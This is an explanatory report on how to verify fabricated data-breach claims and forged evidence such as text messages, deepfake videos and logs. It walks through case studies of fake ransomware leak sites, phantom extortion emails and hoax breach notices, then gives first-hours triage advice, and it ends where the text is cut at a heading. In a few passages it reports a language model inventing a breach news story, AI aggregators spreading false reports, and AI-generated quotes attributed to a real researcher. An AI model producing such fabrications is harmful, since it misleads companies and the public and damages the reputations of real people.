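# Verifying Fabricated Breach Claims and Synthetic Evidence in Business and Legal Disputes

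## What is being faked, and what it takes to verify it

A breach claim is a statement that someone has entered an organization's computer systems or taken its data. Making one takes almost no effort, whether or not it is true. In June 2026, Maine had to take its official breach-reporting portal offline because of fake entries, as Muncaster reported in *Maine Takes Breach Reporting Portal Offline After Fake Entries* (2026). The usual support for a breach claim is a sample, a small set of records offered as proof that the person making the claim holds many more. Lawsuits and insurance claims rest on similar material, such as emails, text messages, invoices, server logs and recordings. A person with ordinary tools can alter or fabricate any of these. Verification means finding out whether such an item is what the person offering it says it is. Security staff, forensic examiners, insurers and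 judges all do some of this work.

In one invented case, a hotel chain receives an email with a spreadsheet listing the names, email addresses, dates of birth and last four payment card digits of 500 guests. The sender claims to hold two million more rows and demands money within 72 hours. In another, a warehouse company dismisses a worker, who sues for retaliation and attaches screenshots of text messages in which her supervisor threatens to get rid of her if she complains about him again. The supervisor says he never sent the messages.

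"Is it real?" is too coarse a question for either case. It breaks into four:

1. Is the item genuine? The 500 guests may be real people, or a program may have invented them. The texts may have passed between two phones, or someone may have composed them afterwards.
2. Does it come from the claimed source? Real names and addresses could come from another company's leak. A real text could come from somebody other than the supervisor.
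3. Is it complete and unaltered? The sender may have padded real rows with invented ones. The worker may have left out the messages before and after the threat.
4. Does it prove the event alleged? The hotel's true guest list could have escaped through a booking agency, or three years ago. A real threat from the supervisor does not establish that the threat led to the dismissal.

A leaked file can contain some genuine data and still be attributed to the wrong source. Troy Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their email address appears in a leak. In February 2017, in *Introducing "fabricated" data breaches to Have I been pwned*, he described a file of 24 million rows that someone had attributed to the dating site Justdate.com. The email addresses belonged to real people, but the file almost certainly didn't come from Justdate.com. None of the dozen or so people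 who answered Hunt's questions remembered joining the site.

The case of the clothing maker Carhartt is nearly the reverse. Hunt (2026), in *A Cautionary Tale About Data Breach Claims, Verification and Carhartt*, examined a dump (a set of files that someone publishes or sells as stolen data) from the extortion group ShinyHunters. It held 15,057 of the company's own staff addresses, along with other internal markers, and Hunt concluded that the breach was almost certainly real. But the headline count of 24.9 million unique email addresses was about twice what it should have been. Only 12.9 million remained after Hunt removed duplicates and synthetic data (records made by a program, not collected from real people). Most likely, Carhartt kept test records in the same database as its customer records, and the thieves took everything.

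Data can also be real and come from the claimed source while the account of how or when it was taken is wrong. A leak from BreachForums, a forum for trading stolen data, supposedly came from a November 2026 intrusion. Someone had copied the data on 11 August, as a new administrator took over, according to research that Paganini reported in *BreachForums leak was copied on handover day in August* (2026). In August 2026, some of the companies in TechRadar's *Millions of stolen records allegedly dumped online by mystery "Hatman" hacker* similarly argued that the data in that case was years old.

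### Three routes to an answer

The strongest test, when available, is to compare the item with records that the fabricator cannot see. The hotel looks up each of the 500 rows in its own guest database. A matching email address is weak evidence, since addresses circulate widely, but a match on the dates of a stay or on an internal guest number that the hotel never prints is strong. When a seller offered what purported to be records of nearly 50 million customers of the car-rental firm Europcar in January 2024, the company said that none of the sample's email addresses were in its database, as Maddison reported in *Europcar denies data breach affecting 50 million customers*. In the warehouse case, the hidden records are the supervisor's phone and whatever his carrier still holds.

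This route has two weaknesses. First, the person doing the comparison usually has an interest in the result, so outsiders have reason not to take a company's denial on trust, but they can run only weaker versions of the test. For Justdate, Hunt tried the site's registration and password-reset pages, which indicated that the listed accounts did not exist, and then wrote to the people concerned. Second, a match shows where the data came from, but not how or when it got out.

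Another route is to examine the item itself for contradictions. Much of this work uses metadata, the information stored with a file about when it was created and with which device and software. eDiscovery Today describes an example from *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California civil case of September 2025 in which Judge Victoria Kolakowski found two video exhibits to be deepfakes, AI-made footage passed off as footage of a real person. One of the plaintiffs tried to shift the blame to the woman the videos purported to show. The judge pointed to the metadata of one video, which listed an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. Both the phone and the software predate Apple's own AI features, which arrived with iOS 18 and needed an iPhone 15 Pro.

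The judge prefaced that reasoning with "assuming the veracity of the metadata", and was right to be cautious, because people can edit metadata too. In any examiner's report, a contradiction can discredit an item, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the item is genuine, because a careful fake may contain none either. Examination also costs money. The same judge was suspicious of further exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to test them.

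The remaining way to verify an item is to check its provenance, the record of where it came from, who held it and how it changed. This works best when the record predates the dispute. Provenance checks rely mainly on three tools, and people often overestimate what these tools can prove.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from every bit of a file. Suppose the hotel computes the hash of each day's access log at midnight and sends it to an outside firm. Two years later, anyone can compute the log's hash again and compare it with the firm's copy. NIST, the US standards institute, specifies the common hash algorithms, and its standard states that any change to the input will "with a very high probability" produce a different result. Nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash, either. A match therefore shows that the log hasn't changed since midnight, but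 not that it was accurate then. If the hotel had kept the only copy of the hash, a dishonest employee could have changed the log and replaced the hash with a new one.

A digital signature adds evidence of who signed a document. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Software computes a hash of the document and transforms it with the secret key, and anyone who has the public key can check the result. NIST's glossary entry *digital signature* lists three things the technique provides when properly implemented: evidence of origin, evidence that the data has not changed, and "non-repudiation", which means the signer cannot later credibly deny having signed. A signature does not make the contents true. People can sign false invoices, and a thief who steals the key can sign anything. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses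 in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so it is not publicly known whether the weaknesses affect any signature scheme now in use.

Chain of custody is the paper counterpart. NIST's *chain of custody* defines it as a process that documents each person who handled the evidence, the date and time of each collection or transfer, and the purpose. The hotel can begin one within the hour by saving the original email, computing a hash of the attachment and noting who makes copies. This protects the sample against later tampering, or accusations of it, but cannot show what happened before the email arrived. Provenance has this problem generally in such disputes, because extortionists do not supply custody records and ordinary text messages carry no signature that the recipient could show to a court. It mostly helps a party that kept good records prove that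 its own material is genuine.

### Producing evidence and persuading with it

None of these tests produces certainty, so it matters who bears the burden of proof. Justice O'Connor (2005), writing for the US Supreme Court in *Schaffer v. Weast*, distinguished two burdens covered by that phrase. The burden of production is the duty to produce some evidence at a given point in the case. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence is closely balanced, and it normally lies with the party asking the court for something. In US civil cases, including job-discrimination suits, that party must usually show that its claim is more likely than not to be true, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. The US Supreme Court reaffirmed this default in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), reasoning that it lets both sides share the risk of error roughly equally.

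The dismissed worker carries the burden of persuasion. Her screenshots, with her testimony that she received them, may well meet the burden of production, though courts apply a separate and fairly modest test before admitting them. If they do, the employer in practice needs evidence of its own, such as phone records, a forensic examiner or at least a believable supervisor, even though the burden of persuasion is still hers.

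According to Mondaq's account of *Lee v. Trees*, a 2017 Oregon case, an employee told investigators that text messages would show she had been fired for ending a relationship with her supervisor. The state labor bureau relied on paper copies of the messages when it issued notices that substantial evidence supported her complaint. The employer asked for the messages in their original electronic form and for the five phones she had used, but received only more paper copies and one phone. It then paid for a forensic examination, which found that most of the texts were fabricated. The printouts that satisfied the bureau lacked the metadata an examiner would need. The employee kept the burden of persuasion throughout, but the employer bore a burden of disproof, meaning the work and expense of showing that an accusation or piece of evidence is false.

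The hotel is in a worse position, because an extortionist doesn't have to convince a judge. The extortionist only needs guests and journalists to believe the claim, or the hotel to fear that they will. Some laws also put the burden of proof on the organization. HHS's *Breach Notification Rule*, part of the US health-privacy rules, presumes a breach after any impermissible use or disclosure of protected health information, unless the organization demonstrates a "low probability" that the data was compromised. A stranger's email claiming a breach is not itself a disclosure, so it does not trigger the presumption. But a hospital that finds its records were improperly disclosed has to rebut it.

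### Why a company can seldom prove that nothing happened

Suppose none of the 500 sample rows match anything in the hotel's database. The hotel can then say with some confidence that the sample is not its data. That claim covers only those rows, and another person with access could repeat the check. A claim that no breach occurred would have to cover every system the hotel runs, every supplier holding its data, and every day on which someone might have got in. No search covers all of that, so the hotel can honestly say only that it searched particular logs for a particular period and found no sign of entry.

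How much a clean search of the logs lowers the probability of an intrusion depends on how likely an intruder was to leave traces. Suppose the hotel initially considers the claim as likely to be true as false, and its logs would reveal four out of five intruders. A clean search is expected if nobody entered and has a one-in-five chance of occurring if somebody did, so the probability of an intrusion drops from 50% to about 17%. If the logs would reveal nineteen out of twenty intruders, it drops to just under 5%. Better logs lower the probability further, but it never reaches zero.

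Real logs have large gaps. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report from Google's incident-response business, found that intruders in its 2025 investigations went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. In espionage cases, and in cases of North Koreans working as IT staff, the median was 122 days. Some intruders went unnoticed for longer by using edge devices, which connect a network to the internet and, according to Mandiant, typically lack standard monitoring. SecurityWeek reports that in 34% of cases the victim learned of the intrusion from an outsider. These figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually noticed, so they probably understate the problem. A company that has seen nothing unusual therefore has only weak evidence that it wasn't breached.

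The supervisor's denial is also a negative, but it is easier to check because it concerns two people and a known period. An examiner can search the phones if they survive, but often they do not survive in usable form. In *Rossbach v. Montefiore*, a harassment suit that SHRM covered, the passcode that the plaintiff supplied failed to open one iPhone, and she had traded in another. The court still found that she had fabricated the texts. Reed Smith's *Fraudulent text messages lead to dismissal with prejudice* describes *Gunter v. Alutiiq*, in which a forensic expert concluded that a fired worker had deleted some messages and that others were "not genuine". A federal court in Maryland threw out the suit in March 2023. It seems sensible to treat all such findings as Hunt treats breach claims, with a range of confidence. Even for Justdate, he allowed a tiny possibility that the breach was real.

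### Older forgeries and what AI adds

Fake breach data is older than today's AI models. Europcar blamed ChatGPT for fake records of its customers, but Hunt doubted this and said that "we've had fabricated breaches since forever". ITPro's *Nearly 50 million Europcar customer records put up for sale* reports his observation that many of the email addresses came from earlier breaches, so AI had not invented them. The security firm Kasada identified the probable tool as Faker, a free programming library that developers use to fill test databases. Kasada's analyst needed about five minutes to see that the data was likely fake.

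It took so little time because scripts of that kind tend to fill each column independently. The Europcar sample had customers living in "Lake Alyssaberg, DC", postal codes that did not match and names that disagreed with the email addresses beside them. A language model can write a record as a whole, so that the town exists and the postal code belongs to it. It can also write a long email thread between two people with different writing habits, then produce the invoice and server log that the thread mentions, with matching details. It can tailor the result to the victim with product names and job titles from the company's website. A patient forger could always have done this by hand for one target, but a model lets the same forger do it for hundreds with little effort. This is an inference from what the tools can do. How many such claims companies already receive is harder to determine.

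Investigators have the same tools. Hunt examined the Carhartt dump with an AI assistant, which at first mistook the test records for genuine customer data. Eleven minutes in, it flagged an implausible number of university addresses, and within about half an hour the evidence that those records weren't genuine was overwhelming. The assistant still missed several sets of duplicates that Hunt found by reading down the list.

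Better fakes weaken examination of the item more than the other two routes, because it depends on the forger's mistakes. Comparison with private records holds up better, because a model that writes an otherwise flawless guest record still lacks the number the hotel assigned to that guest, unless an earlier leak has exposed it.

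## How fabricated breach claims are used to extort and mislead

Many fabricated breach claims come with data too poor to need careful testing, and some come with none. They differ in which part is false. A fabricator may invent everything, including the victims, or attach real records to the wrong company. A seller may present an old theft as new, and a real intruder may exaggerate what he took. A company needs to know which of these it faces, because searching its own network will settle little if the records came from someone else's.

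### Invented victims

On 28 January 2026, a leak site called 0APT appeared. Ransomware gangs encrypt a company's files, usually after copying them, and charge for the key. They use leak sites, typically hosted on the anonymity network Tor, to list their victims and publish the files of those that refuse to pay. According to GuidePoint Security's *GRITREP* (2026), 0APT listed more than 200 victims in about a week. The list mixed real businesses with generic company names that appeared to be made up. Several entries were labelled "Payment Verified", which was odd because companies pay largely to keep their names off such sites.

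The downloadable text files that supposedly listed the stolen documents were more than 20 gigabytes, where GuidePoint would expect less than 10 megabytes. Researchers quoted by GuidePoint thought the server was probably sending random bytes, which look much like an encrypted archive to anyone monitoring the traffic. Tor is slow, so an analyst could spend days downloading a file before discovering that it contained no stolen data. Intel 471 (2026), another threat-intelligence firm, found repeating null bytes (zeros) in partial downloads. GuidePoint also knew of at least two companies listed as victims that had investigated in depth and found no intrusion.

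The operators still tried to make money. They asked prospective affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks for a share of the ransom, for a "security bond" of one bitcoin. Halcyon's *0APT* (2026) describes negotiations in which the gang first demanded a sum in the low six figures and later raised it by 50%. When the target offered much less, the gang deleted the chat.

The best evidence against 0APT came from its feud with a rival gang, KryBit. 0APT published KryBit's internal data on 13 April. KryBit took over 0APT's servers the next day and published their access logs and source code on 15 April. Halcyon's *0APT vs KryBit* (2026) concluded from the logs that 0APT had invented all of its roughly 190 original victims and stolen nothing from any of them. The operators had been running the site from an Android phone. The leak came from a rival and so isn't neutral evidence, but it fits what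 several firms had found independently in February.

The Mogilevich group had tried something similar two years earlier. Within about two weeks it claimed to have breached Epic Games, the drone maker DJI and the retailer Shein, among others, as WatchGuard recounts. It gave Epic until 4 March 2024 to pay, but named no ransom and showed no proof. Epic told reporters there was "zero evidence" for the claim and that the group had not answered its messages, according to PC Gamer's *Group that claimed it stole data from Epic admits it didn't happen*. On 2 March Mogilevich posted a link to what it called a sample of Epic's data, but the link led to a confession that the group's members were "professional fraudsters".

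Mogilevich claimed to have cheated mostly other criminals. Cyber Daily's *Epic Games 'hacker' Mogilevich admits it was a scam operation* (2024) reproduces part of the confession, in which a spokesperson said the group had sold fake ransomware infrastructure to eight would-be hackers. The spokesperson said it had also asked $100,000 for a nonexistent DJI database and let a buyer bargain the price down to $85,000, after persuading him that leaking even a small sample would do damage. Nobody else has confirmed these sums. Cyber Daily, which had reported the group's earlier claims, advised readers to be skeptical of the confession too.

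### Real records, wrong company

The incident-response firm Coveware uses the term "phantom incident" for an extortion demand over an attack that has not happened. Coveware's *Phantom Incident Scam Threatens Release of Corporate PII*, which includes examples from 2019 and 2021, describes an email sent to senior executives. The sender claims to have bought the company's employee records on a criminal market to keep them out of worse hands, and to want only reimbursement. The email sets a deadline only hours away and demands an exact sum, such as $32,500, presented as what the records cost.

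The email includes a small sample of data on real current or former employees, usually with their Social Security numbers. According to Coveware, so much stolen personal data is already on sale that a scammer can filter a large collection by employer. The details are real, but the company probably didn't leak them. In one case the sample included an employee who had joined after the supposed date of the breach. The demand for immediate payment was another warning sign, because real data extortion usually involves a long negotiation in which the victim asks for further proof.

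Extortion emails persuade largely because the payment is small compared with the cost of a real breach. Coveware put the average cost of a data breach at roughly $4 million, so an executive who half believes the email may see a five-figure payment as cheap insurance. Older scams aimed at individuals work the same way, using a password from a past leak to convince the target. These scams are still circulating. In July 2026, ThaiCERT's *Data Leaked by ShinyHunters Used in Sextortion Email Scam* (2026) warned of senders who pose as ShinyHunters, write to addresses from its earlier leaks and demand $2,000 in bitcoin.

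A second version of the corporate scam makes a simple comparison with private records unreliable. The scammer registers many accounts on the target's own website, over time and under different names, then presents the list as stolen. The company finds every account in its records and wrongly concludes that somebody has its customer database. Coveware observed that such accounts often follow a visible pattern and typically never log in or buy anything. The trick does not work on details that customers never see, such as the hotel's internal guest number.

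### Old data and exaggerated thefts

In August 2026 a seller using the name TheHatman offered to sell employee records from almost a dozen large organizations, including 1.7 million from McDonald's, 800,000 from Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and 425,000 from Vodafone. The seller did not ask for a ransom, and claimed to have used compromised logins to download the records from the companies' Microsoft Azure directories. Vodafone told ITPro that its data was old and no more revealing than a business card.

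TCS said in a filing to India's National Stock Exchange, quoted by TechRadar, that the information appeared to be more than four years old. It added that the seller claimed to have guessed passwords and worn down employees with repeated login prompts, and that TCS had been using strong safeguards against both methods for over two years. The safeguards are evidence of an old theft only if the seller was honest about the method. The security firm Hudson Rock thought malware that steals saved passwords was the more likely method, and it judged the data "likely highly authentic".

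*McDonald's Employee Data Appears in Leak, Seller Claims 1.7M Records Stolen* (Paganini, 2026) reports an analysis of 8,000 sample rows that passed every test available to outsiders. The analysts could not establish when the rows were taken, or whether the seller had 1.7 million of them. Calling leaked data old is convenient for a company, and here that explanation is plausible but unproven. There is better evidence that the extortion group RansomedVC recycled data. GuidePoint cites the researcher Jon DiMaggio, who found that the person behind the group bought some of its data or stole it from other criminals. That person also admitted inventing some attacks and creating fictitious data to deceive a victim in September 2023.

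Deliberate inflation of a small theft is harder to establish, because an outsider has to know what the thief holds. The test records that Hunt found could explain Carhartt's inflated count without anyone lying, so that case is not a clear example. Coveware's database-deletion cases are a closer match. Criminals broke into large numbers of poorly protected cloud databases, wiped them and left notes in which they claimed to have a backup. One note threatened to publish the data unless the victim paid 0.08 bitcoin within ten days. The intrusions and the damage were real, but Coveware thought the backups probably did not exist, because it is very difficult to copy hundreds of databases quickly.

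### Stories with no data

In early March 2025, executives at US organizations, mainly in healthcare, received letters from someone claiming to be BianLian, a well-known ransomware group. The envelopes bore a Boston return address and the stamp "Time Sensitive Read Immediately". The letters included a QR code for paying in bitcoin within ten days. The FBI's *Mail Scam Targeting Corporate Executives Claims Ties to Ransomware* (2025) put the demands at $250,000 to $500,000 and reported no known connection between the senders and the real group.

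The letters contained no sample of stolen data and no way to reply, which GuidePoint Security's *Snail Mail Fail* (2025) identified as a departure from normal practice. The writer explained this by saying that the group no longer negotiated. As proof, he offered links to BianLian's real leak site, but the addresses were already widely known and the site showed only that BianLian had stolen from other companies. The English was nearly perfect, with longer sentences than in BianLian's usual notes. Above all, GuidePoint saw no sign of a ransomware intrusion at the organizations that received the letters. One of its analysts told The Register that, as far as the firm knew, nobody had fallen for them.

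Maine closed its breach database in June 2026 because of false notices. Whoever submitted them did not ask for money. One notice, on imitation letterhead of the social platform VRChat, reported a breach affecting 2.4 million people. Another reported a breach affecting 10 million people at the messaging service Discord. Breach notices are usually credible because companies normally file them against their own interest, but Maine's system published submissions without verifying them, according to Bitdefender's *Maine forced to take down data breach portal after fake notices*.

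UploadVR, a news site, wrote to the employee who had supposedly filed the VRChat notice, and the message bounced. VRChat then said that no such employee existed. On 12 June the Maine Attorney General called the VRChat and Discord reports hoaxes by an unknown entity unrelated to either company. The Discord report may have sounded familiar because Discord had disclosed a real breach the year before. SecurityWeek noted that the earlier breach exposed the identity documents of roughly 70,000 people.

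A false breach story may arise without anyone deliberately creating it. CyberScoop's *Ghost breaches*, an opinion article by Mary Catherine Sullivan and Brett Callow of the consultancy FTI, describes three incidents. In one, a language model generated a detailed news story about a breach that never happened. A reporter at a reputable outlet asked the company for comment, and within hours its staff were drafting statements. In another, a news outlet's website redesign gave its old articles about a real breach new timestamps, and AI-powered news aggregators then presented the breach as a developing story. In the third, a cybersecurity publication ran AI-generated quotes attributed to a well-known researcher in an article about an email fraud said to have cost a UK company nearly a billion pounds.

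Only the first of these is clearly a breach that AI invented from nothing. In the second, the breach was real but the date was wrong, and the third centered on made-up quotations. Sullivan and Callow name none of the companies because, they say, full details could cause harm. CyberScoop says it confirmed with both of them that the incidents took place, so the evidence is essentially their word. They also work in crisis communications, a service that companies in this position would buy. The accounts may still be true, but outsiders cannot check them.

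### What the fabricators want

The obvious motive for fabricating a breach claim is ransom. A target may pay if it cannot tell whether anyone broke in, or if it cares more about the publicity than about whether the claim is true. Halcyon suggested that some companies might pay 0APT just to have their names removed from its site.

Other criminals are also promising targets. They expect secrecy, they are used to buying goods they can't inspect, and they are unlikely to go to the police. That would explain why Mogilevich sold access to tools it did not have, and why 0APT wanted a bond from affiliates before it had any confirmed victims.

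A long victim list can also help a new gang recruit affiliates, who prefer a gang that looks busy. FunkSec, which appeared in late 2024, used a rudimentary encryption program written with AI tools to gain credibility for a data-auction site and a forum, though GuidePoint judged that neither attracted many users. A group calling itself Babuk Locker 2.0 borrowed the name of an older gang. Allender and Sirokova (2025), writing for the security firm Rapid7, found that the program circulated as Babuk in the group's affiliate channel was LockBit 3.0, another gang's product.

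There is less evidence for two other motives. Help Net Security's *Fake data breaches* warns that a rumor of a breach can lower a company's share price, and that criminals might use one to distract security staff from a real attack. Someone who had bet against the shares could profit from the fall in price. Both motives are plausible, but nobody has shown that either explains any of the cases above. Muncaster could find no clear motive for the Maine filings beyond mischief.

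### How common it is, and what AI contributes

There is no reliable count of fabricated breach claims. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit, counted a record 3,332 publicly reported US breaches in 2025, but that figure doesn't show what share of the reports were false. Companies that discard an email about an invented breach have little reason to announce it. Those that pay may never learn that the breach was invented, and would probably keep quiet if they did. Most documented cases are ones in which the fabrication was exposed, so they may make fabricators look less skilled than they are.

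Counts based on leak sites have the opposite problem, because anyone can add entries. Intel 471 ranked the ransomware group Qilin as the most active of January 2026, with just over 100 claimed breaches. 0APT, which had no victims, listed about twice as many in roughly a week. An analyst who counted listings without checking them would have ranked 0APT above Qilin.

People often attribute fabricated claims to AI but seldom show evidence for it. The legal directory Chambers published a warning that extortionists now add convincing AI-made falsehoods to the data they steal, for instance to suggest wrongdoing by executives. Current models can easily produce such material, but that does not show that extortionists are using them to do so. Europcar also blamed ChatGPT, an explanation Hunt doubted. Researchers suspected that a program had generated 0APT's company names, but it could have been a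 simple script rather than AI. The polished English in the BianLian letters might have come from a model or from a fluent writer. FunkSec's use of AI is better supported, but it involved software rather than false records.

AI may have done more to spread these claims than to create them. GuidePoint found that some threat-intelligence sources were still describing 0APT as a sophisticated new group more than a week after it appeared, and suggested that unchecked AI-generated content might be partly responsible. Intel 471 reported that some of the real companies on the list had apparently begun incident response.

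### Why established groups usually have the data

Extortionists also have reasons to be truthful, so these cases don't show that most are bluffing. If a gang plans to threaten a hundred companies and the first catches it lying, the rest are less likely to pay. Researchers at the security firm Cyderes told Computer Weekly that mature groups typically spread out their announcements and supply proof to strengthen their position. Affiliates care about honesty too. In CyberScoop's *0APT ransomware group rises swiftly with bluster*, Jason Baker of GuidePoint asked why a gang that lied so brazenly about its victims would not also lie to its partners.

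ShinyHunters behaves as though its credibility is valuable. In May the FBI (2026) warned that extortionists often rely on "real or exaggerated claims" of access to sensitive information. In September the group announced that it had breached the FBI in revenge, and gave the bureau a week to correct or withdraw the report containing that sentence. It insisted that its threats were "never a bluff" (Arntz, 2026, *ShinyHunters claims FBI breach was revenge for "false" report*). Five days later it told Waqas that it had never planned to publish or sell the data, and that the ultimatum was part of a marketing campaign (Waqas, 2026, *ShinyHunters Says FBI Data Won't Be Leaked When Ultimatum Ends*). So by its own account the ultimatum was a bluff, whether or not the theft was real. A group's record of holding genuine data is fairly good evidence that it has some this time, but weaker evidence of how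 much it has or what it will do with it.

Reputation also offers no protection when the sender is an impostor. Whoever sent the BianLian letters used the reputation argument too, assuring targets that "our industry only works if we hold up our end". New groups have no reputation to lose, which makes their first claims the least reliable, yet some go on to carry out real attacks. Halcyon points out that FunkSec and the new Babuk both listed dozens of victims without support before disclosing confirmed ones. In February, Halcyon found that 0APT also had working encryption software, although Intel 471 thought the sample it examined was unfinished.

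## Checking a breach claim in the first hours

A company has to start work on a breach claim before it knows whether the claim is true, and French figures suggest that it shouldn't guess. ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, identified 460 possible data leaks in 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *France*, 42% were linked to real compromises and the rest were false or recycled. ANSSI could confirm only 80 claims of data theft, according to its *Cyber Threat Overview 2025* (2026). The French original, *Panorama de la cybermenace 2025*, makes clear that this means 80 of all the claims brought to the agency, but gives no total. The English version can be misread as 80 of the 196 incidents mentioned just before. An unconfirmed claim may still be true, and claims that reach a national agency may differ from those that reach an ordinary company.

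The first questions on ANSSI's triage card for suspected leaks, *Fuite de données* (2025), are whether the claim is credible, whose data it is and how it got out, in that order. ANSSI advises setting a short time limit and accepting rough answers at first, including "I don't know". The French health sector reissued the card in March 2026 as *Fuite de données* (2026), with the same opening questions. The current US guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), covers incidents in general.

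### Save the claim and the oldest logs

Both the claim and the evidence for or against it can disappear, so staff should preserve them first. They should save the original email as a file, because forwarding it usually loses the header that records its route. For a forum post or leak-site entry, ANSSI's companion card on containment, also titled *Fuite de données* (2025), recommends a screenshot that includes the date, time and web address. Staff should then hash each file and record the hash in a running log. ANSSI says each log entry should give the time, the person responsible and what happened, and it advises against keeping the log on a system the intruder may be able to read. Staff can keep the log on paper. If the post has already gone, a researcher or journalist may have a copy, which the company should record as second-hand.

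System logs usually overwrite their oldest entries, so the company should export those first, to a disk that it then disconnects. It should also lengthen the retention period and record more detail from then on. Even if the company cuts access to a service, it should leave the machines running, because shutting them down can erase evidence and disrupt operations. ANSSI describes an organization that discovered a large intrusion in 2025 and unplugged its data center. This may have prevented worse damage, but it halted operations and caused lengthy disruption. Closing one known entry point too early can also hide the others.

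Data still leaving the network is an exception. In a confirmed outside attack, ANSSI ranks blocking the outflow above preserving logs. An unverified email doesn't justify the same haste.

### Who is making the claim

Anyone can claim to be a well-known group, so the company should first check whether the claim appears on the group's own site or came through a contact channel the group is known to use. If it did, the company can consider the group's record. By August 2026, Hunt had reviewed nearly 100 breaches on ShinyHunters' site and found none in which the group had fabricated data, so a new claim there probably involves some real data. An unfamiliar name is little help in judging whether a claim is true, so the company should move on to the data.

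The person making the claim may believe it. In *You can't trust hackers and other data breach verification tales*, Hunt says he very regularly hears from people who got data from someone else and repeat the lie they were told, so it is worth asking the person where the data came from. If the warning comes from an employee or business partner, ANSSI suggests asking what evidence they can supply.

Ten articles based on one forum post amount to one source, though companies and journalists often treat press reports as confirmation. When Hunt first counted almost 25 million addresses in the Carhartt files, a similar number reported elsewhere seemed to support his count. Both counts almost certainly included the same test records. Automated threat feeds and supplier risk scores can also pick up a false story, as Sullivan and Callow warn in their CyberScoop article. Business partners may then cut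 their connections to the company, which makes the story look true.

### Getting a sample and asking for proof

The files offered as proof of a breach may already be public, combine several older leaks, or belong to a partner. ANSSI advises collecting everything the claimant has published, checking the metadata for an author and date, and searching the company's own systems for the same file names and contents. Statistical tests on the records can come later, because looking up rows in the company's own database is quicker and usually more informative.

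The company should use a sample of the allegedly stolen data that the claimant has sent or posted openly, and open it on an isolated machine in case it contains malware. Paying a seller for a sample is a poor first step because it funds a criminal and may be illegal, depending on the country and the seller. Police, the national cybersecurity agency or a security researcher may already have a copy. If nobody can supply one, the company can still search its own systems for signs of an intrusion.

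Judging the whole dump by rows that the seller picked is a common mistake. Gandharv (2026), in *TCS Says Leaked Employee Data 'Appears To Be' Over Four Years Old*, reports that the seller claimed to have more than 800,000 records and attached about 6,000. That is less than 1%, and even if every row is genuine, the sample doesn't show that the rest exist.

In a proof-of-possession request, the company picks records at random and asks the sender for a detail from each that was never public and has not appeared in an earlier leak. If a hotel has two million guest records and the sender holds only the 500 in the spreadsheet they sent, the chance that they hold a given random record is 1 in 4,000. A sender who holds half the database has a 1 in 32 chance of answering five requests correctly. The request must not give away personal data, so a booking reference is a better prompt than a guest's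 name. Adding one reference that doesn't exist may catch a sender who invents answers.

A correct answer shows that the sender can access the record now, but not when or where the data was copied. A sender with a working login, or a bribed employee, could look up the answer after receiving the request, so the company should monitor who opens the chosen records. A lookup minutes after the request could expose the account being used.

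Silence from the sender is weaker evidence, since a real thief may hold only part of the data or suspect a trap. Writing back shows the sender that the company is worried. Lawyers and police should see the request before it goes out, and some companies will reasonably decide not to send one.

Some intruders offer proof without being asked. *ASOS Hackers Hijack App Notifications, Claim Snowflake Data Breach* (Waqas, 2026) reports that in October 2026 attackers sent notifications through the ASOS shopping app, claiming to have compromised the retailer's account at Snowflake, a cloud data service. The notifications were good evidence that the attackers had access to the messaging system, but not that they had copied a customer database. However, ASOS said the attackers might have accessed customer details.

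### Looking for traces of entry

One team should search for an intrusion while another tests the data, because logs expire while analysts study the sample. An intrusion may have happened even if the sample is fake. The person making the claim may be bluffing while somebody else has access, or a real intruder may send invented rows because the theft failed. ITPro quotes Huseyin Can Yuceel of the firm Picus Security, who praised Europcar for checking its database and said that it had "confirmed there was no breach". That check could discredit the sample, but it couldn't show that nobody had entered Europcar's systems.

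The sample can help to date the theft. If its newest genuine record dates from 9 March, nobody made the copy before then, and the search should start from that day. Several kinds of records are worth checking:

| Where to look | What a real theft might leave | Why it might leave nothing there |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in records | A new device or location, many failed attempts, a burst of login prompts | The thief used a stolen password or session from a plausible location |
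| Database logs | One account reading or exporting far more rows than usual | The database doesn't log reads, or the thief copied a backup |
| Outbound traffic | A large upload, or a file-transfer tool that staff don't use | The data went to an ordinary cloud service, or never crossed the office network |
| Cloud audit logs | A new access key, changed permissions, a bulk download | The service logged changes to settings but not reads of files |
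| Suppliers' systems | An export from the supplier's copy | The company's own logs don't cover that copy |

Checking for activity at unusual hours can miss a breach. Between 2023 and 2024, ANSSI handled attacks in which intruders copied email accounts during the working day to avoid detection, and connected through commercial proxies that disguise a user's location. For outbound traffic, ANSSI suggests alerts for rclone and rsync, two legitimate copying tools that thieves also use. An alert doesn't prove theft, because an administrator may have run the tool for a backup.

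A clean log search is much weaker evidence if the company keeps its logs for only a short time. In the earlier example, a clean search of logs that would reveal four out of five intruders lowered the probability of an intrusion from 50% to about 17%, but only if the logs covered the whole period. Suppose any theft was equally likely to have happened on each of the last 240 days, but the logs go back only 90. They would reveal just 30% of intruders, and a clean search would lower the probability only to about 41%. The company should record the dates and systems that each search covered.

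Another common mistake is to check only the company's own network. The group Cl0p exploited a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite in August 2025 and took data from hundreds of companies, according to ANSSI. When a claimant names many victims at once, the company should suspect a shared product or supplier. It should send its suppliers the list of fields in the sample, the likely dates and at most a few rows of data, and ask them to preserve their logs and search for exports. If a supplier doesn't answer, the check is incomplete. If the sample contains passwords, the company can't wait for an answer, because attackers can use the passwords against its own accounts, as NCSC New Zealand's *Responding to third-party data breaches* warns.

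### Four outcomes

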